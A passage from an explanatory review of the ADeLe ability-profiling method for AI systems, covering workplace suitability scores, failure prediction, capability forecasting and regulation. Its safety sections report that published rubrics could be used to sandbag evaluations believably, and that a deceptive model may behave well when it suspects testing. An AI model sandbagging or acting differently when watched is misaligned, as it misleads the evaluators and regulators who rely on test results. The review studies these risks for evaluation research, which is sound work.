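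Reading the table from top to bottom has a more basic problem. The authors do not assume that a given level means the same on different rubrics, so level 4 for working memory may be harder or easier than level 4 for theory of mind. If the object permanence rubric gives low levels to questions that are in fact hard, every system will appear weak at object permanence. Such differences between rubrics could explain why all six systems share a profile shape. Comparing systems on one dimension, along a row, avoids this problem.

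### Asking employees what matters

Other researchers estimate how AI will affect jobs by asking experts which tasks it could do, or by recording what people already use it for. Prunty and colleagues object that forecasts about AI go out of date with each new model and that usage records cover only what people do with today's systems. They prefer to ask employees about their work, because employees know what their jobs involve even if they are poor judges of a new model, and jobs change more slowly than models.

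They collected 539 questionnaires and kept the 410 that passed a quality check. Of these, 85 came from employees of partner companies and 325 from people recruited online. Respondents worked in six job domains, from warehouse work to programming. Each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and managing people. For each activity, respondents then designed a "robot helper" by picking the five capabilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them.

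The answers were similar across activities. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and procedural memory received the most points for almost every activity, though social abilities mattered more for activities such as building rapport. The company and online groups gave similar answers for most activities but agreed poorly on the use of physical tools and on coding, which only about 20 respondents rated.

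A system's suitability score for an activity is an average of the system's capabilities, weighted by these points. By default, the team uses a geometric mean, which amounts to an ordinary weighted average of the logarithmic values in the table. Suppose an activity is weighted 60% on language and 40% on planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with capabilities of 5.03 and 4.25, would score about 4.7. GPT-4o mini has nearly the same language capability, at 4.93, but only 0.03 for planning, so it would score about 3.0.

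Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. When the authors varied how far strengths could offset weaknesses, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place only for administration, and only at the most extreme setting. But the activities had such similar weights that the 18 rankings are largely the same ranking repeated, so this stability is less impressive than it sounds. The same two models also had the highest plain accuracy on the battery, at 73% and 68%, so an organisation that looked only at average scores, a practice the authors criticise, would have picked the same model.

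The profiles could be more informative about the other four systems, whose order changes between activities. For example, GPT-4o mini scores highest of the four on building rapport, although it answered fewer questions correctly than two of the others. But the scores are uncertain enough that, on average, their 95% intervals overlap for about nine of the 15 possible pairs of systems.

The team also combined each activity's suitability with its importance to suggest where an organisation should begin. Across the whole sample, researching, administration and data analysis ranked highest. For one anonymous company with 35 respondents, the clearest opportunities were communicating and researching. The team counted an activity as suitable if its score was above the median for the company's activities, so about half would have qualified however good or bad the AI systems were. The team notes that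 an organisation could set an absolute threshold instead.

### What the scores leave out

The employees rated how important each capability was to the work, but nobody measured what level of it the work demands. Language may be vital to answering routine customer emails even though the emails require only a low level of it. A system far above that level still gets a higher suitability score than one just above it, although both could do the job. Prunty and colleagues therefore describe the scores as comparative, not as probabilities of success.

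Employees may also overlook the abilities most important to the report's case for testing basic abilities, which is that a job can depend on one that people never think to mention and that a machine lacks. Respondents seldom chose object permanence, metacognition or spatial reasoning. The report suggests, plausibly, that this is because people use them without noticing. As a result, object permanence, the systems' lowest score in the table, hardly affects their estimated suitability for any work.

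Another difficulty is coding's low suitability score, which, averaged over the six systems, ranks 11th of the 18 activities, below listening and building rapport. Yet Rabanser and colleagues cite coding assistants as an example of AI that is already widely used, helped by programmers who review the output. Prunty and colleagues suggest that people rely on planning and procedural memory to write code, while AI systems often succeed by statistical pattern matching. If so, a description of what the work requires of a person can be a poor guide to what it requires of a machine. The small number of respondents for coding may also have distorted its score.

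The tests covered models on their own, mostly with text questions. Companies increasingly deploy agents, in which software around the model supplies memory, tools and a way to keep track of a task. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a monitor that tracks things in the background, so the model doesn't need object permanence itself. An agent could therefore succeed where the model's profile suggests failure, or fail in ways that a test of the model alone would miss.

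Most importantly, the team did not compare its suitability scores with how well any system performed at work. The *Nature* paper, by contrast, checked its predictions against real answers on held-out benchmarks.

The main remedy Prunty and his colleagues propose is to score workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test questions. This would put demands and capabilities on one scale, so the method could give a probability of success. They considered this at the start but judged it impractical, because employees could not score every instance of their work and few jobs have a ready-made collection of tasks for a language model to score. They also want to check the scores against results from deployment, add tests with images, tools and longer tasks, and fit a single statistical model to many AI systems. They suggest measuring propensities as well as capabilities.

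Prunty and his co-authors think the most consequential extension would be to profile human workers on the same dimensions, using selections from the same test battery, and then assign work to people, machines or a combination. Prunty has developed the idea in a related paper on "reverse Turing tests", whose abstract is on PhilPeople, a website where researchers list their work. The machine has become the judge in the sense that algorithms increasingly help to decide whether a person or a machine should do a task.

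The practical obstacle is that a person can answer only a small part of a battery of nearly 20,000 questions. The rubrics' levels are also based on the researchers' intuitive sense of how many adults could meet each one, and have yet to be validated against human performance. An error in the levels would matter more than a misjudged AI pilot, because an employer could use the resulting profile to decide who keeps which work.

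## Value for safety, forecasting and regulation, and uptake by others

A prediction of failure makes AI safer only if someone acts on it before the system does the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a developer could have the system decline a task when the assessor predicts it will fail, and that a company with several models could send each task to the one most likely to succeed. An organisation could also define a "safety operating area", a range of demands within which the system is reliable enough to use. They also mention using predictions to monitor AI systems and to guide red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

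The whole team made these proposals, and Prunty's own August 2026 report is about the workplace. Another co-author makes the most detailed argument about AI safety in an Effective Altruism Forum post, presented as a personal view.

### Acting on predicted failures

In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues plot how many questions fall into each ten-point band of predicted success for each model. One can use these counts to estimate the effect of declining every question on which the model's predicted chance of success is below 50%. The estimates below use the midpoint of each band as its success rate, which is reasonable because the assessor is well calibrated on familiar tasks.

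| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 24% | 8% |
| Failures avoided | 62% | 33% |
| Correct answers lost | 8% | 3% |
| Error rate without the rule | 29% | 16% |
| Error rate on questions still answered | 14% | 11% |

The rule would halve GPT-4o's error rate but help o1 much less, because about two-thirds of o1's failures are on questions that the assessor predicts it will get right. On unfamiliar benchmarks, where the assessor is worse at ranking o1's answers, the benefit would probably be smaller still. The supplement also describes an earlier experiment in which a small language model learned to predict a larger one's results and rejected nearly half of the larger model's failures in advance.

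Zhou and colleagues write that assurance is "guaranteed" inside a safety operating area, which is too strong. The assessor gives o1 at least a 90% chance of answering each of 8,926 questions correctly, but even with a success rate of around 95%, o1 would fail on several hundred of them. That may be acceptable for a homework helper but not for a system that calculates drug doses. People still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable for each use, because the method can't determine it.

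Overoptimistic assessors are less of a problem when choosing between models. If they overrate every model equally, the best choice stays the same. But routing questions to different models can improve accuracy only when different models are best at different tasks, and in Prunty's workplace report one model came first for all 18 activities. The main gain might then be lower cost, since a cheaper model could take the questions it is nearly certain to get right.

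### What a dangerous-capability test measures

AI developers and governments test whether models could help someone do serious harm, for instance by attacking computer networks. The co-author's post suggests using demand profiles to check what such tests measure. A cybersecurity test might require only knowledge of the subject, or also the ability to plan and carry out an attack. A test of deception might depend heavily on knowledge of software engineering.

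The distinction matters when a model fails. Suppose a model does badly on a hacking test because it can't find the relevant lines in a very long log file. An evaluator might conclude that it can't hack, even though a search tool would remove the obstacle. Such mismatches occur in practice, as with MedCalcBench, the medical test that mostly measures attention. Zhou and colleagues warn in the supplement that underestimating abilities is a particular problem for regulators concerned with safety.

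However, the first version of ADeLe can't make the distinction in the co-author's cybersecurity example, because none of its 18 scales measures planning. The co-author lists planning and execution as future work. Prunty's August 2026 rubrics include planning, but on a merged scale that also covers other abilities, so evaluators would need new questions that test planning separately.

The co-author also says the whole approach assumes that there is a set of universal cognitive abilities and that the existing literature covers it well. If a superhuman system had abilities unlike any in people or animals, no existing rubric would cover them. This risk is modest for today's language models but greater for the systems that people most want to test.

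Zhou and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could use the published rubrics for sandbagging, or deliberately making a model underperform. The provider would make the model fail more often on questions with higher demand levels, so that its ability profile looked believable. An evaluator who checked for that pattern would find nothing wrong.

They also say a developer could use the same technique for good, by making a model refuse or fail questions above a chosen demand level. They think this could work better than unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. But the model would still be able to answer the restricted questions, so a user who got around the restriction could get the answers.

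### Ability and propensity

An ability profile describes what a system can do, but much of AI safety concerns what it tends to do. Two models with identical profiles could differ greatly in how often they deceive users. Low ability can be reassuring, since a model that can't plan can't carry out a complicated deception, but the profile of a model that can plan doesn't show whether it would attempt one.

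The co-author accepts this and calls the distinction crucial for safety. The post proposes also measuring propensities, including deception and goal-directedness, and testing how they change with the situation. A model might be honest in ordinary conversation but deceptive when the stakes are high or its objectives conflict. The team also plans to add self-control, the capacity to act on one's intentions despite competing motivations. The co-author hopes this will help explain why jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) work on some models.

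With enough data, an assessor could estimate the chance of unsafe behaviour in a given situation, and a developer could keep the model out of situations where that chance is high. The co-author presents this as a complement to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

Measuring propensities would take more than adding a few rubrics to the existing method. On an ability scale, more ability is never worse, and success becomes less likely as a task's demands rise. Zhou and colleagues point out that propensities may not follow this pattern, because both extremes of a personality trait are usually bad. For example, a model with too little caution might delete a user's files, while one with too much might refuse to open them. Evaluators would have to find an acceptable range for each trait, which could differ between situations.

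Suitable data would also be hard to get. The assessors learned from thousands of recorded successes and failures, but serious deception may be much rarer in tests, and a deceptive model has a reason to behave well when it suspects it is being tested. An assessor trained on its test behaviour could therefore be well calibrated during testing and badly wrong afterwards.

The team has published plans for propensity scales, but its rubrics do not include one. In the March 2025 preprint, the team invited other researchers to add scales for propensities and values, and it repeated the invitation in the *Nature* paper a year later. In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues still listed propensities among their suggestions for future research.

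The co-author mentions one possible drawback for safety. According to the post, developers can't train a model directly on ADeLe's evaluations, but they could use the profiles to find and improve its weakest abilities, which would speed up AI progress.

### Predicting models that don't exist yet

The held-out benchmarks tested whether an assessor could predict how a known model would do on new questions. Forecasting, however, usually means predicting what a future model will be able to do. Each assessor learns from one model's answers to the battery, so an assessor can't be trained for a model that doesn't exist yet.

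Zhou and colleagues come closest to forecasting in the supplement, where they plot curves of ability against model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). The curves cover five Llama models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and four distilled DeepSeek models, from 1.5 to 32 billion. In both families, nearly every ability rises with size but gains little between the two largest models. They argue that ability is a better measure for this purpose than accuracy, which can't exceed 100% and may never reach it if some answer keys are wrong.

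That is weak evidence of a general law, because it comes from only nine models, and the largest Llama is version 3.1 while the other four are version 3.2. Size also predicts poorly once training methods change. In the preprint, the distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters answers 69.8% of the battery correctly, slightly more than the 68.3% for the Llama model with 405 billion, which a forecaster who had only the Llama curve would not have predicted.

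The supplement describes a rival method by Ruan and colleagues that is better suited to this kind of forecast. It infers a few hidden capabilities from many models' benchmark scores and relates them to the computing power used in training. It can then predict a new model's average score on a benchmark, but only if the analysis already covers both the model's family and the benchmark. ADeLe can make predictions for a new benchmark but not for an untested model.

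METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has a better-known way to forecast AI progress. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates for models going back to 2019, so forecasters can extend the trend. The estimates depend partly on which tasks are used. When *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of 33 models with a larger set of tasks, each horizon changed somewhat, though the new figures were generally within the old margins of error.

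The ADeLe Team calls METR's idea very similar to its own volume scale, published a few weeks earlier, which rates how long a task would take a competent person. Both define ability as the point at which a system succeeds half the time. But METR measured how long people took, while ADeLe uses a language model's estimate. The ADeLe battery also has few long tasks, with only 48 instances at the top level of volume.

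The ADeLe Team argues that any single dimension has limited power to explain and predict results. Its tests support this, since an assessor with only volume, atypicality and unguessability did much worse on held-out benchmarks than one with all the scales. A profile should therefore be more informative than a time horizon for deciding whether a model can do a particular job. METR's measure has a unit that people understand and a much longer record, which are advantages for tracking progress over several years.

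*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* tries to get a similar trend from ADeLe. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab sorted 21 models by release date and combined the 18 scales into ten groups. For each group, it fitted a straight line through the models that were the best so far when released. Abilities rose in every group, and the line fitted well in all of them except possibly attention. On most of the volume scale, each level stands for about ten times as much human working time as the one below, so a straight line there means that task length grows exponentially, which agrees with METR's trend.

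The Policy Lab also added a human reference from 183 questions in TIMSS, an international school test. It imagined a student who correctly answers every question that at least a fifth of 13- and 14-year-olds got right and fails the rest. Models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in every area where the comparison was possible. The comparison is only approximate because no real student is so consistent, but it gives readers a way to interpret the levels that they would otherwise lack.

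The Policy Lab argues that if the trends continue, even the weakest abilities of AI systems will eventually exceed those of the best humans. It calls its evidence mild, partly because the tests use only text. The projection is also uncertain because the newest and strongest models have the most influence on the trend's direction, but their ability levels are the least certain because they are extrapolated above level 5. The analysis also does not hold back recent models to check whether the trend in earlier models would have predicted them.

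### What regulators could use

Zhou and colleagues say policymakers and regulators urgently need rigorous evaluation that works at scale, and could adapt the team's open-source software to their own concerns. The ADeLe Team adds that the method could become a standard framework for policymaking and security audits. The supplement is more cautious, saying the work isn't a definitive solution and advising people to use it critically.

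Demand-level evaluation might help regulators apply the European Union's AI Act, which, according to the supplement, defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. No fixed benchmark can represent everything such a model might do. An ability profile covers more of it, but a regulator would still have to decide what levels count as competent and on how many scales a model must reach them. Because the team hasn't yet calibrated the levels against people, a legal threshold such as level 4 would be hard to defend in court.

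Computing requirements are unlikely to be a major obstacle. According to the supplement, running the full battery on a large model can take hundreds or thousands of hours of processor time, but the team says this is much less than major developers and regulators typically use. A reduced version with 6,179 instances takes about a third of the processor time and produces similar profiles.

Policymakers already have an alternative in the AI capability scales that the OECD published in June 2025, on which experts assign levels to AI systems. The ADeLe Team considers its own approach more robust because it uses the systems' test results, but grants that the OECD's is simpler and can be a useful complement, especially for policymakers. In its 2026 case for adoption, the team names no regulator, government institute or standards body that uses ADeLe.

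### Who has taken it up

Much of the publicity comes from institutions involved in the work. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* promotes the method and says that a Microsoft grant programme supported it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* overstates the result by describing the paper as resolving a long-running debate about whether AI can reason. The paper explains why some studies reached opposite conclusions, but it doesn't settle what counts as reasoning.

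The AlphaGalileo press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* quotes the authors as saying that reasoning models are better at "understanding what a user is actually asking". If this refers to the mind-modelling result, it goes beyond the evidence, which comes from relatively few questions about what people think and feel.

The clearest technical reuse is *Scales++*, by Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025). Its four authors work at Thomson Reuters, the University of Oxford and Imperial College London, and none of them co-wrote the *Nature* paper. They wanted to estimate a model's score on a large benchmark by running it on only a few questions. Existing methods choose those questions based on earlier models' answers, which is expensive and assumes that future models will fail on the same questions.

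Bean and colleagues choose the questions by their demands instead. GPT-4o scores each question on 16 of the ADeLe scales, and a clustering algorithm groups questions with similar demands and picks one from each group. The researchers run the new model on this selection and weight each result by the size of its group. They also fit a curve of success against demand on each scale, as Zhou and colleagues do, and use the curves to predict the model's results on the remaining questions. The final estimate combines the weighted results with these predictions.

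The average error was 3.2% with 0.25% of the questions in the Open LLM Leaderboard collection, and 2.9% with 2% of those in Humanity's Last Exam. An error of three points matters for a model that scores 10% but hardly matters for one that scores 70%. The preparation costs less than an eighteenth as much as the older approach because it takes 16 annotations per question instead of answers from about 300 models.

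This is good evidence that the demand levels contain useful information about questions, even when used by researchers who didn't design them. It doesn't test ADeLe's main claim, because Bean and colleagues predict a model's total score after running it on part of the same benchmark, whereas Zhou and colleagues predict individual answers on benchmarks that the assessor wasn't trained on. Both teams also use GPT-4o and the same rubrics, so *Scales++* can't show whether the levels are correct.

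The Policy Lab makes the most specific criticism. It compares a hypothetical question at level 5 for reasoning and level 2 or below for everything else with one at level 5 on all 18 scales. The second should be much harder, but both count equally when the method calculates reasoning ability. Models can also take shortcuts. A question might require the reader to work out the distance between two obscure villages from several documents, but a model that had already learned the distance could answer without any of the reasoning that the rubrics record. The Policy Lab expects its overall trends to hold despite these problems, which is plausible, but the problems matter more when explaining a single failure.

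Other researchers have moved towards profiles with several dimensions, but they use their own categories. The ADeLe Team cites Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed a definition of human-level AI in 2025, and Google DeepMind, which published a cognitive framework in March 2026. The team objects that neither provides general scales of difficulty. The team also notes that Anthropic has discussed the instability of Epoch AI's index, a rival measure. This supports the team's diagnosis of the problem but does not show that Anthropic favours its solution.

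There is little public commentary on Prunty's part in any of this. Prunty's name appears mainly in lists of authors.
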